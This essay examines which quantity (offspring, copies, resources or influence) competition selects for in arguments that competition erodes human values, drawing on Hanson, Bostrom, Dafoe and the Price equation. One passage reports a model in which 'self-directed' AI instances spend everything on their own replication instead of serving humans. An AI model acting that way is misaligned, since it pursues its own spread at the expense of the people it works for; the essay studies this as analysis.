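# Which quantity does competition maximize? Offspring, copies, resources and influence in arguments that competition erodes human values

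## What is a fitness currency, and why does the argument that competition erodes values need one?

Some of the things people care about make them worse at competing. A firm that respects its customers' privacy may earn less from advertising, and a government that breaks up its largest companies may see foreign giants take their business. According to the value erosion argument, competition that lasts long enough removes values that make their holders less successful, however worthwhile those values are. Dafoe (2020) coined the name in *AI Governance*, pointing to earlier texts by Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson. Dafoe began with the race to build advanced AI, in which developers in a hurry have reason to cut corners on safety, and then generalised to anything people value that makes them less competitive. Dafoe's examples from today's world economy were privacy, relative equality and markets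 free of monopoly.

The spread of farming may be an earlier example. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives this account as a plausible reading of the evidence. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win when they fought foragers over land. The foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were hungrier and sicker than foragers and most people would probably not have chosen the change. Assadi concludes only that fitness and moral worth are different properties, and that it would be strange to assume they always go together.

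The farmers gained both people and land. Because the two rose together, nobody telling the story has to choose which one counts as winning, but other cases do require that choice.

### The argument in steps

The argument's structure comes from biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ, their differences are associated with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. These principles don't mention genes, and Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that writers use summaries like this when they extend evolutionary thinking to new domains such as cultural change. Applied to values, the argument has the following steps.

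1. People, and the organisations they run, differ in what they value.
2. They pass their values on, so that those who come after them tend to share those values.
3. What they value affects how well they succeed against others.
4. The competition goes on for a long time, and nobody stops it or changes its terms.
5. So the values that make for less success shrink, and in the end they may vanish.

Steps 1 to 3 together make up selection, in which a trait becomes more or less common because those who have it do better or worse than those who lack it. Nobody has to intend the result. Step 4 might not hold. Assadi discusses three things, any of which might let people keep a value that puts them at a disadvantage in competition: a world government, strong agreements among many states, and weapons that favour the defender so heavily that a group can ignore its rivals.

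Step 2 is a weaker requirement than it may seem. Values can pass by birth, to the extent that children inherit a temperament along with their parents' genes. They can also pass by teaching, as when a church instructs converts or a firm trains recruits, and the teacher then needs no children. A digital agent, being a file on a computer, could pass on its values by direct copying, almost without error. Godfrey-Smith points out that selection requires only that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of their parents' generation. A devout family whose children mostly drift away can still take part in selection, provided that its children are devout more often than the neighbours' children are.

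People who hold a value can also give it up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe described how a group with an advantage puts pressure on the rest, who either adopt its ways or lose their resources to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same possibility for a period of very fast growth driven by AI, in which conscientious actors lower their standards to keep up. The value declines while its former holders prosper, because they imitate their competitors instead of being replaced by them. Imitation depends on step 3 just as replacement does, since an actor who is falling behind must have less of some quantity than its competitors.

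Step 3 is incomplete because it doesn't say what counts as success. Suppose that a taste for hard work and thrift leads people to have fewer children and save more money. Whether the taste makes them more successful depends on how success is measured. Step 5 has the same gap, since a value can "shrink" by losing adherents or by keeping all its adherents while they grow poorer. The argument has to use the same unit throughout. Showing that generous people end up with less money doesn't show that there will be fewer generous people, unless having less money also leads to fewer children or fewer converts. Step 2 has to use the same unit as well. A fortune can keep supporting a value only as long as whoever inherits the fortune inherits the value too.

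A fitness currency is the quantity whose growth we use to measure success in competition. The word comes from the study of how animals feed. Kay and Adler (2003) explain that biologists often use the energy an animal gains as a "surrogate currency for fitness" to keep foraging experiments manageable. But in the model presented in *Foraging currencies, metabolism and behavioural routines* (2013), no simple currency accounts for an animal's behaviour once its bodily condition matters. A single convenient measure can therefore mislead us about foraging animals, which is a reason to be careful when choosing one for firms and states.

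### Four things one might count

In ordinary biology, the fitness currency is offspring, meaning children and, through them, later descendants. By this measure, a couple with six children has higher fitness than a couple with one, regardless of what either couple owns.

Copies matter for agents that run on computers. A copy is one running instance of a digital agent, such as an AI or a still hypothetical emulation of a human mind. When a shop's help assistant answers four hundred customers at once, it has four hundred copies running. In September 2026, OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem.

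Resource share is the fraction of all wealth, computing power, energy or territory that somebody controls. It can fall without the holder losing anything, because the total can grow. For example, a farmer who owns a tenth of a village's fields and keeps the same fields will own less than a tenth once the neighbours clear new land.

Influence is the ability to change what happens, by any means, including money, votes, persuasion and force. A village doctor with a small house and no savings may have a lot of influence if half the village asks the doctor how to vote.

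One person can score very high on some of these currencies and zero on others. Suppose a founder has no children, builds a large company and leaves the whole fortune to a foundation for rural schools. Fifty years after the founder's death, the foundation's trustees still hire people who believe in the cause, its investments have grown a little faster than the economy, and two governments have adopted its curriculum. The founder scores zero on offspring and, like every human being, zero on copies. The founder scores very high on resource share, if the foundation's holdings count as the founder's, and perhaps even higher on influence. A sister who raised five children and left no money scores high on offspring but low on resource share and influence.

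Competition worked against the founder's choice of schools over family if we count offspring, but the choice is gaining ground if we count resources and influence. Step 2 also holds for resources and influence, since the foundation passes on the founder's values by charter and by training. A defender of the offspring count could reply that the foundation needs recruits, who have to come from other people's families. If devotion to the cause kept every recruit childless, the foundation would always depend on families who felt differently. But it would not have to decline, since it may go on finding recruits as long as there are families and it has money to pay.

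Even after we choose a fitness currency, which values win still depends on the contest. The currency defines what counts as winning, but it doesn't guarantee a single ranking of competitors. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, doubts that there is any single metric of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land, and three rivals may each beat one of the others and lose to the third.

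### Whose success?

The founder's case also involves a second choice, whose success to count, which is easy to make without noticing. The founder is dead and the family line has ended, but the foundation is thriving. One can count the success of persons, families, firms, states or AIs, and the answers may differ even when the currency is the same. A firm whose staff work seventy hours a week may gain wealth while their households gain none.

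Biologists met a similar difficulty and separated the thing that gets copied from the thing that competes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* uses "interactor" for an entity that meets its environment as a cohesive whole, so that selection acts on it directly. In the value erosion argument, values get copied, and people or organisations compete. A speaker can leave it conveniently vague which organisations those are. For example, Dafoe (2022) cites the notes Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a hearing in Congress. If somebody proposed breaking up Facebook, he planned to reply that the company was a "key asset for America" and that a break-up would "strengthen Chinese companies". He was treating a threat to the firm's market position as a threat to the nation's. Perhaps a break-up would threaten both, but showing that takes a further argument.

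The choice of currency matters more with AI, because an AI might compete for itself or for someone else. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model the case in which AIs compete for themselves and success means more AI instances. Families of related AI systems multiply when people deploy them, vary through training and compete for computing resources. An "aligned" instance spends part of its resources on serving humans, while a "self-directed" one spends everything on its own replication.

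Economists call someone who acts on another's behalf an agent, and the one they act for the principal. Here the agent is an AI, and the principal may be a person, a family, a firm or a state. A familiar problem is that agents have their own interests and know things their principals do not. Dafoe adds that an AI may be far more intelligent than its principal, who may not even know what questions to ask. An obedient AI faithfully does what its principal intends, because somebody has solved this problem.

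There is some reason to expect AIs to lean toward obedience. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AIs are more likely to be servile than domineering, because developers and users select them for satisfying users' desires, whereas natural selection favoured organisms that looked after themselves and their young. This pressure may not last. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection can favour service to humans while AIs depend on humans to restore them after failures, but the advantage can disappear as AIs learn to manage alone. Perfect obedience is therefore an assumption, but it is useful because it shows how much of the value erosion argument still holds when the AIs themselves cause no trouble.

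Carlsmith separates labour from the values that direct it and from what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to watch their children at night, the guard does the work, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents care about. An AI could take the guard's place and earn money, negotiate and, if need be, fight for its owner. Human labour may then be worthless, but human values could still compete, because the AIs would be competing to advance them.

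Even if AIs do what their owners intend, the owners can want different things. Suppose two families have equal fortunes and equally able, equally obedient AIs. One family tells its AI to reinvest all its income. The other wants half of each year's income for music, travel and the care of an old aunt. After thirty years of ordinary returns, the first family is much richer, though both AIs obeyed. Carlsmith distinguishes the disadvantage of having to get an AI to pursue a goal at all from the disadvantage that comes with the content of the goal, such as a refusal to lie or steal. Better alignment, meaning better methods for making AIs do what their principals intend, removes only the first disadvantage. The second family has lost if the currency is wealth, but if it also raised four children and the first family raised none, a biologist counting offspring would say it had won.

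Obedience may even strengthen step 2. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi observes that AIs need not age or die and might preserve complicated values indefinitely, which could help humanity choose its future. But if competition continues, preserving values this faithfully would also remove a source of drift that obscures competition's effects, so a principal's values would rarely rise or fall except with the principal's fortunes.

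### Over what period?

Counting offspring too early can make the wrong competitor look fitter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives the example of a bird that hatches a large brood and loses all of it, because the food, divided equally, is only enough for a smaller brood. A count on the day of hatching would put this bird ahead, even though none of the brood is alive a few weeks later.

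The speed of reproduction can matter even when individuals leave the same number of offspring. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which every individual splits into two, but type A does so every day and type B every second day. Each individual leaves exactly two offspring, so counting offspring per individual doesn't distinguish the two types. But after four days, one A has become sixteen and one B has become four.

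Choosing when to measure is even harder for wealth and influence, because people can decide when to spend. A foundation that pays out half its money in its first ten years will look like a failure if we measure its share of resources at the end of that decade. If its pupils go on to run the country, measuring its influence forty years later may give a very different result. Assadi mentions groups that might compete as hard as anyone until they are safe from their rivals, and only then turn to what they care about. Until then, counting their wealth or numbers might not distinguish them from people who want growth for its own sake.

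## What do the main versions of the argument count?

The earlier texts that Dafoe pointed to were by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Both wrote about a far future in which competition has gone on for a very long time. They seldom state which quantity they are counting, but it can usually be inferred from their wording. It differs between texts and sometimes changes within a single text.

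### Hanson's race for empty stars

*Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997) asks whether evolutionary pressure would change what our descendants want. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) works out an answer for settlers of other stars. In its model, a craft, or "seed", lands at a star and grows into a colony, which lives on the star's resources until it launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty stars, so each star goes to whoever gets there first. Colonists vary in what they want, no central power makes them behave alike, and the process goes on for a very long time.

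Eventually, the colonists at the front of the expansion are those whose ancestors moved outward fastest. Hanson writes that they "must travel at the maximum sustainable average speed". Colonists with other priorities have fallen behind. Success here means position, or how far out a line of colonies has got by a given date. Position differs from offspring, copies, resources and influence, though it may lead to any of them.

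In the model, x is the distance a seed flies, T is the time from one landing to the next, and G is the number of living seeds a colony can expect to deliver to the next stop. Colonists at the front must maximise x/T while keeping G at 1 or more, because a line with G below 1 dies out. G equals R/(C × A), where R is the resources the colony has built up, C is the resources needed for each seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. Faster seeds need more resources, and a colony that launches early has had less time to build up R, so colonists that spread faster leave fewer offspring.

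Colonies at the front give up offspring for speed until they have no surplus left. If they could still double in number with each generation, some could launch a little sooner, leave fewer offspring and pull ahead, and their descendants would then make up the front. This stops only when an average of one seed from each colony survives to found another. The lines that win the race therefore don't grow, while colonies in the lines that fall behind "increase in number" from one generation to the next.

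The two counts can rank the same lines of colonies in opposite order. In an invented case, two lines spread by hops of equal length. In the first, each new colony founds one more after 100 years, while in the second, each founds three after 200 years. After a thousand years, the first line is ten hops out and its newest generation is a single colony. The second is only five hops out, but its newest generation has 243 colonies, if it could find enough empty stars.

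Numbers matter in Hanson's model. His colonists choose where to send seeds by multiplying the expected number of successful landings by the value of landing at that place and time, and they value places nearer the front more highly. If every colony counted equally, his prediction that colonists will "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge" would be much less secure. It would still hold at the front, but most settled space will eventually lie far behind it. Hanson assumes that colonists there keep the preferences of ancestors who were once in the lead. He leaves to later work the possibility that selection changes those preferences after colonists fall behind.

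If we count resources, meaning the matter and energy that somebody controls, slow settlers might do as well as fast ones. Faster settlers reach more space, because the volume that a wave of settlement covers grows with the cube of its speed. By Hanson's figures, a second wave moving at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach only about half as much space. But the leading colonists don't stay to use most of what they reach. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the "slow-burning trunks mostly untouched", and he suggests that this could explain why astronomers see so much unused starlight and matter. Slower settlers could come later and use what the first wave left behind.

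The prediction also needs many generations. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that settlers in Hanson's model make short journeys, which gives selection many generations to act. Settlers who cover long distances in one flight would go through only a few, and competition among them might lead to different strategies. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also argues that the settlers' character depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

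Hanson isn't always so careful about what he counts. In one sentence of *The Great Filter*, his essay on why we see no signs of other civilisations, he says competition pushes colonists towards "a maximum feasible economic growth rate", because those who travel too slowly or choose not to replicate "become outnumbered by others". Economic growth, travel speed and the number of colonists are three different quantities, and his claim holds only if all three rise together.

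### Descendants, biological or artificial

In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson (2009) counts offspring. He imagines our distant descendants looking back in amazement at an era of delusions and "non-adaptive values". They will note that we "took far less than full advantage of the reproductive opportunities our wealth offered". Here he treats wealth as a means of having more children. Elsewhere in the essay, he says wealth also lets people act on crazy beliefs and still live long, happy lives.

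In Hanson's forecast, the descendants themselves live near subsistence, earning little more than they need to survive. Average income has risen because economies have grown faster than populations, but he argues that economic growth cannot continue indefinitely. An economy that doubled every century for a million years would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. Meanwhile some groups, such as the Hutterites, a religious community with very large families, already grow much faster than their neighbours. Unless strong central controls prevent it, he expects groups like these to outgrow the economy and bring income per person down to near subsistence. He adds that people will be basically happy all the same.

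Only part of this argument holds if families compete to have the most wealth rather than the most offspring. The number of atoms limits the growth of wealth just as it limits population growth. But the poverty comes from spreading limited wealth over as many people as it can support, and a family competing for wealth would have no reason to do that. It might raise one heir in each generation and pass on the fortune undivided. A reader of the essay doubted the premise for a different reason, expecting whoever was in charge to restrict reproduction once it caused trouble.

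Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, counts descendants. He argues that evolution selects for creatures that do whatever it takes "to have more descendants in the long run". People now have a mix of habits and desires that led to children in the past. Someone who wanted descendants as such could work out how to have them in circumstances that no ancestor had met. Hanson expects this flexibility to win, until our descendants know "that they simply value more descendants". His prediction covers artificial descendants as well as biological ones, so copies of a digital mind count alongside children. Influence, whether over a crowd or over a government that controls reproduction, matters only as a way of getting more descendants.

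### The purple example

Hanson thinks that many people misjudge their own success because they see one of their habits spreading and conclude that they are winning. In his example, your actions might be increasing the use of the colour purple throughout the world, but your ability to promote purple depends on a package of other things, such as your energy, your money and the upbringing that gave you your tastes. If purple does little to help the rest of the package reproduce, and the rest is reproducing less than its rivals, you are probably losing. Once the rest has shrunk enough, purple will stop spreading and will probably decline.

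Suppose a thousand enthusiasts each persuade ten outsiders to wear purple, and the outsiders never persuade anybody else. The enthusiasts are so busy persuading people that each generation of them is half the size of the one before. They win 10,000 new wearers in the first generation, 5,000 in the second and 2,500 in the third. If the habit dies with its wearers, the number of people in purple halves each generation. If every wearer passes the habit to one successor, the total climbs to 15,000, then 17,500, and levels off at about 20,000. In either case, a census in the first generation would show purple spreading fast.

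Third, the outsiders might become recruiters themselves, and purple could then spread without the original enthusiasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains that learning from people other than one's parents may allow a trait to spread even though it reduces its bearers' fitness. Hanson could answer that the package now includes whatever makes the new recruits persuade others, and that this has to reproduce too. That seems right, but it stretches the word "descendants" so far that the childless founder's foundation would have plenty of them.

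The same question affects Hanson's argument about altruism. He argues that if you build a useful bridge and have fewer long-run descendants as a result, civilisation gets a bridge today but will have fewer people inclined to build bridges later. This follows if the inclination passes mainly from parent to child, but it may not if young engineers pick it up by admiring the bridge.

Two readers' replies to *On Evolved Values* directly address which quantity to count. One cautioned against using "more descendants" to describe even ordinary evolution, because the key metric there is inclusive fitness, which also counts relatives who are not descendants. This reader wrote that for evolution without genes, the relevant metric "depends on how reproduction works". A digital mind that copies itself, a company that opens branches and a state that annexes its neighbour all reproduce in some sense, but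 it is hard to say what to count across all three.

The other reader, citing territorial animals, suggested that most future agents may be small ones that care about replicating themselves, while most territory belongs to agents that care about controlling it. The reader compared the first kind to workers, who become more numerous, and the second to states, which become larger. A state that holds its land for ten thousand years doesn't need descendants. If so, Hanson's prediction is right about the typical agent but wrong about the agents that control most territory.

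### Has Hanson's currency changed?

Hanson's later posts are about whole cultures. *Our Big Oops* begins three hundred years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that often suffered war, famine and disease. If a culture drifted into harmful habits, its neighbours soon replaced it. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then into a single culture that the world's elites share. Cultures hardly ever die now, and activists change norms quickly, for reasons that have little to do with survival. Technology and business practice still evolve well, because individuals and firms can easily try something different. But norms that everyone has to share can drift into what he calls maladaptation, and the main remaining corrective is differences in fertility, which take centuries to act.

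This version compares cultures instead of lines of descent, and it also partly changes the measure of success. The peasant cultures succeeded by lasting, and one could fail because its people starved, were conquered or took up their neighbours' ways. For the present day, Hanson goes back to counting births. He projects that insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which have been doubling every twenty years, would dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, a group of 300,000 people would double fifteen times in 300 years and reach nearly ten billion. When a reader asked by what standard a culture could count as maladapted, Hanson replied that people are biological and that a lineage without adaptive behaviour soon ceases to exist.

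If we count adherents instead of births, the elite culture is winning, at least for now. It has absorbed nearly all its rivals, which makes it perhaps the most successful culture in history. Another reader of *Our Big Oops* objected that Hanson was confusing two kinds of inheritance, noting that slavery went out of cultural fashion but few people died in the process. Hanson's precedent for the Amish is the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire, which owed a great deal to conversion. His projection also assumes that the children of the Amish will stay Amish through fifteen doublings, despite a rich and attractive culture next door. He concedes that the projection is naive and doesn't call it very likely, though he thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario.

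Hanson's *Neo Social Darwinism* gives the broadest version. He argues that to promote something long after your death, you have to promote things that will last, or things that promote other things that last. Someone who wants people to be playing the cello in three hundred years could raise musical children, but could also found a school or start a movement. This version counts influence over the distant future, and descendants are one means to it. Hanson guesses that the people most likely to promote your cause will be people like you. That guess could be wrong for a value that spreads easily by teaching, without harming the argument. He also thinks that very long lives and very durable artefacts have little influence over long periods at present, which partly answers the objection about territorial animals, though a state that lasted ten thousand years would be a counterexample.

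### Bostrom's two scenarios

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways evolution might make the world more complex and much worse. In the first, "The Mindless Outsourcers", uploads (emulated human minds) copy themselves, and it eventually becomes possible to split minds into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload can then hire modules to do its arithmetic, find its words and finally run its life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to those that outsource. The result might be a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious.

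In the second scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers may still be conscious, but their lives consist of dull, intense labour. Love, humour, games and art have become rare or disappeared because they no longer help anyone compete.

In Bostrom's paper, losing out seems at first to mean being less productive. Modules that follow a common standard are "economically more productive", and uploads that do things for themselves are "less efficient". In the second scenario he asks what "will maximize fitness", but he describes the winning work as aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". In the next section he counts children, remarking that people who wanted as many as possible would donate sperm or eggs. He then turns to uploads, whose copies are their offspring and whose population could double in days or less. Among rival powers, the winners are again those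 that put economic productivity first.

When Bostrom proposes changing which traits succeed, he explicitly defines "reproductive success" broadly, to cover births, the duplication of uploads and "the spread of forms of organizations". But a broad definition doesn't make these quantities move together. He reports in his notes that university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of education, and that Hutterite women had nine children on average. These figures would be surprising if economic output decided who left the most offspring.

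Poverty could link productivity to income and copies. Bostrom argues that uploads who were free to copy themselves would multiply faster than any economy could grow, even one that spread through space at the speed of light. Average income would fall until they could no longer afford to copy themselves often. An upload that lives by its work could then pay for another copy only if it earned more than its own computing costs. Productivity, income and copies would rise together, and the hobbyists would fall behind on all three. But an upload that owns the computers and lives on the rent could pay for copies without working, or make none and keep the money. So if we count copies or income instead of productivity, Bostrom's conclusion still holds for workers near subsistence but not for owners.

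### Two senses of "outcompeted"

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and keep up their hobbies, and he distinguishes two senses in which others might outcompete them. In the first, competitors gradually obtain the eudaemonic agents' resources until those agents have none left and become extinct. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their shares of the population and of the world's wealth keep shrinking.

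The second sense combines share of population and share of wealth, which can change independently. Suppose a thousand eudaemonic agents and a thousand rivals each own half of everything as a group. If the rivals copy themselves until there are 999,000 of them living on the same half, the eudaemonic agents fall from 50% of the population to 0.1% but still own 50% of the wealth. Bostrom probably would not call this a disaster. His complaint about the second sense is that competitors use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to more meaningful use, and in this example the rivals haven't taken any of the eudaemonic agents' resources.

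Bostrom uses shares of wealth to describe which agents are winning, but he judges how bad the result is by the absolute amount that eudaemonic agents own. Later in the paper, the goal is to maximise "the total quantity of resources possessed by eudaemonic agents", or at least to keep it above zero. Bostrom adds that other agents, such as property-owning robots without feelings, could be welcome even if they reduced the eudaemonic fraction, provided that they increased this total. If eudaemonic agents go from owning half of 100 units to owning a tenth of 10,000, their share falls from 50% to 10%, but they own twenty times as much as before.

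Whether the second sense leads to the first depends on how strictly property rights are enforced. Under strict enforcement, the eudaemonic agents could keep what they already own, although more efficient competitors would eventually beat them to any unclaimed territory. Bostrom doubts enforcement would be perfect. Powerful competitors might seize property by force or persuade governments to pass unfair laws, and because the eudaemonic agents produce less, he expects resources to flow away from them on balance.

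Eudaemonic agents might survive even a war over resources. When two species live on the same resources, ecologists expect the less efficient one to die out, but Bostrom points out that intelligent agents can form alliances, which need not divide eudaemonic agents from the rest. Advanced minds might also be able to commit to an alliance permanently, in a way that others could check. Some eudaemonic agents could then make a good bargain with the coalition that later wins, and remain safe from it. So if influence is the quantity that matters, a hobbyist who is worse at every kind of work could outlast a tireless worker who chose the wrong allies.

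## How can the same value spread in one currency and shrink in another?

Bostrom's hobbyist, who earns little but picks the right allies, ends up with less wealth than others but may gain more influence. We can use a short equation from evolutionary biology to work out how one value can have both effects.

### An equation that works in any currency

George Price published the equation in 1970. Biologists use it to follow the average of a trait from one generation to the next. The part that describes selection is:

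change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w

Here z is each member's value for the trait, such as height or hours of prayer a week. For a value that people either hold or don't, we can set z at 1 for holders and 0 for everyone else, so mean z is the fraction of the population that holds it. Success is w, the number of units each unit of today's population contributes to tomorrow's. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of the two, which is the average of w × z, minus the average of w times the average of z. It is positive if members with a high z tend to have a high w, and negative if they tend to have a low one. If it is zero, the value is neutral in that currency. Dividing by mean w measures success relative to the average, since one extra child makes more difference where most people have two than where most have ten. The result is the selection differential, the part of the change in mean z that is due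 to some members succeeding more than others.

The algebra doesn't depend on what w is. It may be heirs, converts, bushels of wheat or the factor by which a fortune grows. But changing w also changes what we are averaging over. When w is heirs, each person counts once, and mean z is the fraction of people who hold the value. When w is the growth of wealth, each unit of wealth counts once and has its owner's z, so mean z is the fraction of wealth owned by people who hold the value. If we put wealth growth into the equation but keep averaging over people, the result will soon match neither fraction.

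### Two types over ten generations

In a hypothetical population, two types of people, A and B, differ in one value, such as how much they want a large family. Each type starts with 100 people and 100 units of wealth. In every generation, each A leaves three heirs, and the As' total wealth grows by a factor of 1.5. Each B leaves one heir, and the Bs' total wealth grows by a factor of 2.5. The example ignores marriage and assumes for now that heirs share their parents' values.

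Let z be 1 for A and 0 for B, so mean z starts at 0.5 in both currencies. If we count heirs, w is 3 for A and 1 for B, with a mean of 2. The average of w × z is 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by the mean of w gives a change of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25, so A's share of people rises from 50% to 75%. If we count wealth, w is 1.5 for A and 2.5 for B, again with a mean of 2. The average of w × z is 0.75, so the covariance is −0.25 and the change is −0.125. A's share of wealth falls from 50% to 37.5%.

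| Generation | A's people | B's people | A's share of people | A's wealth | B's wealth | A's share of wealth | A's share of influence (half people, half wealth) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 75% | 150 | 250 | 37.5% | 56.25% |
| 2 | 900 | 100 | 90% | 225 | 625 | 26.5% | 58.2% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 100 | 96.4% | 337.5 | 1,562.5 | 17.8% | 57.1% |
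| 5 | 24,300 | 100 | 99.6% | 759 | 9,766 | 7.2% | 53.4% |
| 10 | 5.9 million | 100 | over 99.9% | 5,767 | 953,674 | 0.6% | 50.3% |

A type's wealth grows by the number of heirs per parent multiplied by what each heir gets relative to what each parent had. For A this is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and for B it is 1 × 2.5 = 2.5. A has three times as many heirs per parent, but each gets only a fifth as much as a B heir, so A's share of the population grows while its share of the wealth shrinks. If each A heir got more than a third as much as a B heir, both shares would grow.

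The last column assumes that influence depends equally on a type's share of people and its share of wealth. A's influence rises for two generations, because its share of people grows faster than its share of wealth shrinks. After that, A's share of people has little room left to grow while its share of wealth keeps shrinking, so its influence falls back towards 50%. In the end A has nearly all the people and B nearly all the wealth, so neither type vanishes. The 50% comes from the equal weights. If share of people made up 70% of influence, A's influence would settle at 70%.

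This reassuring result depends on adding the two shares. Multiplying them might be more realistic for an army, which is of little use without both soldiers and weapons. After one generation, A's score would then be 300 × 150, or 45,000, against 25,000 for B. After two generations, it would be 202,500 against 62,500, and B's share would keep shrinking towards zero.

The growth rates could hardly stay fixed for ten generations, either. By then each A would have less than a thousandth of a founder's wealth, and each B more than 9,000 times a founder's wealth. People that poor might not be able to raise three heirs, and people that rich could hire many of the poor. The arithmetic shows only that the same value can spread in one currency while shrinking in another. We would need evidence on fertility and income to know whether real families give up wealth by having more children.

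### When heirs change their minds

The full Price equation has a second term, for heirs who differ from their parents. This term is the average of w × (change in z from parent to heir), again divided by mean w. Suppose that in the example a third of A's heirs in the first generation adopt B's values and take their inheritance with them. A and B then have 200 people each. Selection has added 25 percentage points to A's share of people and conversion has removed 25, so A is back at half even though it had three times as many children as B.

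Conversion worsens A's position in wealth. The converts take 50 of A's 150 units with them, leaving A with 100 and B with 300. A's share falls to 25%, and selection and conversion have each lowered it by 12.5 points. Forecasts based on birth rates, such as Hanson's for the Amish, therefore depend on the conversion term staying small.

Opposite pressures can also arise within a single currency. Frank (2024), in *Natural selection at multiple scales*, describes organisms that live in separate patches. Within a patch, greedy individuals beat prudent ones, but a patch full of prudent individuals uses its food more efficiently and sends out more offspring than a greedy patch. In Frank's simplest model, an individual's success is (x/y) × (1 − y), where x is its own competitiveness and y is the average in its patch. Selection settles at a competitiveness of 1 − r, where r is the correlation between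 neighbours. Competitiveness is therefore highest when neighbours are no more alike than strangers (r = 0) and falls to zero when they are identical (r = 1).

Frank can derive a single outcome because success within patches and success between them are both measured in offspring. People and wealth have no common unit, so combining them requires an exchange rate, like the one the half-and-half formula used for influence. The result depends on which rate is chosen.

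Without a stated rate, writers may be tempted to use whichever currency suits their current point. McShea (2023) warns against this kind of slip in *Evolutionary Success*, with the example of a writer who cites population growth as proof of humanity's success through most of history and then cites population control as further proof. Either standard might be reasonable, but the writer has switched from one to the other. An admirer of type A could do the same by praising its numbers in the early generations and its resilience in poverty later on.

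### Babies and students

Sober (2006), in *Conceptual Issues in Evolutionary Biology*, sorts models of selection by how a trait is inherited and by what counts as success. In ordinary biology, organisms inherit traits through genes and succeed by having babies. In a second kind of model, success still means having babies, but traits are learned. If children learned from their parents to avoid incest, and avoiding it led to healthier families, the habit could spread even in a population of genetically identical people. In a third kind, traits are learned and success means "having students", which Sober uses to cover any successful influence that works through learning. He credits the phrase to Peter Richerson, who helped develop such models.

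Sober gives an example from economics. Firms may pursue profit because their managers are clever, or because firms that don't pursue it go bankrupt. The second explanation involves selection, but it doesn't require any manager to die or remain childless, because a firm's way of doing business persists or disappears with the firm.

His main case is the fall in Italian birth rates in the nineteenth century, from about five children per woman to about two, which Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman had modelled. In some animals, smaller broods leave more survivors, but Italian women could easily have raised more children than they did. Measured in babies, the new habit was only two-fifths as fit as the old one. It spread anyway, and in parts of the country it apparently spread from the most educated class downwards.

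Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman found that small families could not have spread if daughters had learned family size only from their mothers. Women must also have learned it from friends and from their mothers' contemporaries. And they must have found small families attractive while these were still rare, because copying the most common family size would have kept families large.

A habit that leaves women with three-fifths fewer children can still spread if it gains a modest number of converts, at least while it is rare. In a rough example, 10% of women have two children and the other 90% have five. If every daughter copied her mother, women with small families would make up only 4.3% of the next generation. But if 6% of the daughters from large families switched to small ones, the share would stay at 10%, and if more switched, it would rise.

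If we count babies, the Price equation has a negative selection term and a positive term for daughters who changed their minds. If we count students instead, we credit each convert to the woman who inspired her, and the selection term is positive. Both methods give the same number of women with small families in each generation, but whether selection favoured or opposed the habit depends on which currency we choose.

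When a value attracts students but leads its holders to have fewer babies, the gain does not necessarily outweigh the loss. In *Sociobiology and the Extension of Evolutionary Theory*, Sober treats the outcome as something to settle case by case. Ideas have the advantage of speed, because an idea can reach many people in the time it takes to raise one child. But a movement that recruits quickly may also lose its recruits quickly, and then birth rates could decide the outcome.

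How well a value spreads to students can also depend on how many people already hold it. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson used this to explain self-sacrifice, with Japan's kamikaze pilots as their opening example. People who sacrifice themselves have fewer babies. But if newcomers copy the majority more than proportionally, so that a newcomer to a group with 70% altruists has perhaps an 80% chance of becoming one, then altruism spreads where it is common and selfishness spreads where altruism is rare. Groups drift towards one extreme or the other, and groups of altruists last longer. Sober reports that Boyd and Richerson admitted they had little or no psychological evidence for such a strong tendency to conform.

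Sober's more general reservation is that these models trace the consequences of an idea's being attractive but don't explain why it is attractive. Given that educated Italian women preferred small families, we can calculate how that preference would spread, but we need historians to explain why the women had it. Similarly, predicting that the values with the most students will prevail is no use unless we can say beforehand which values those are.

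### Is cultural fitness a confused notion?

Some critics think the idea of counting students is confused. Ramsey and De Block defend it in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, partly by arguing that biological fitness has the same problems and that biologists still work with it well enough.

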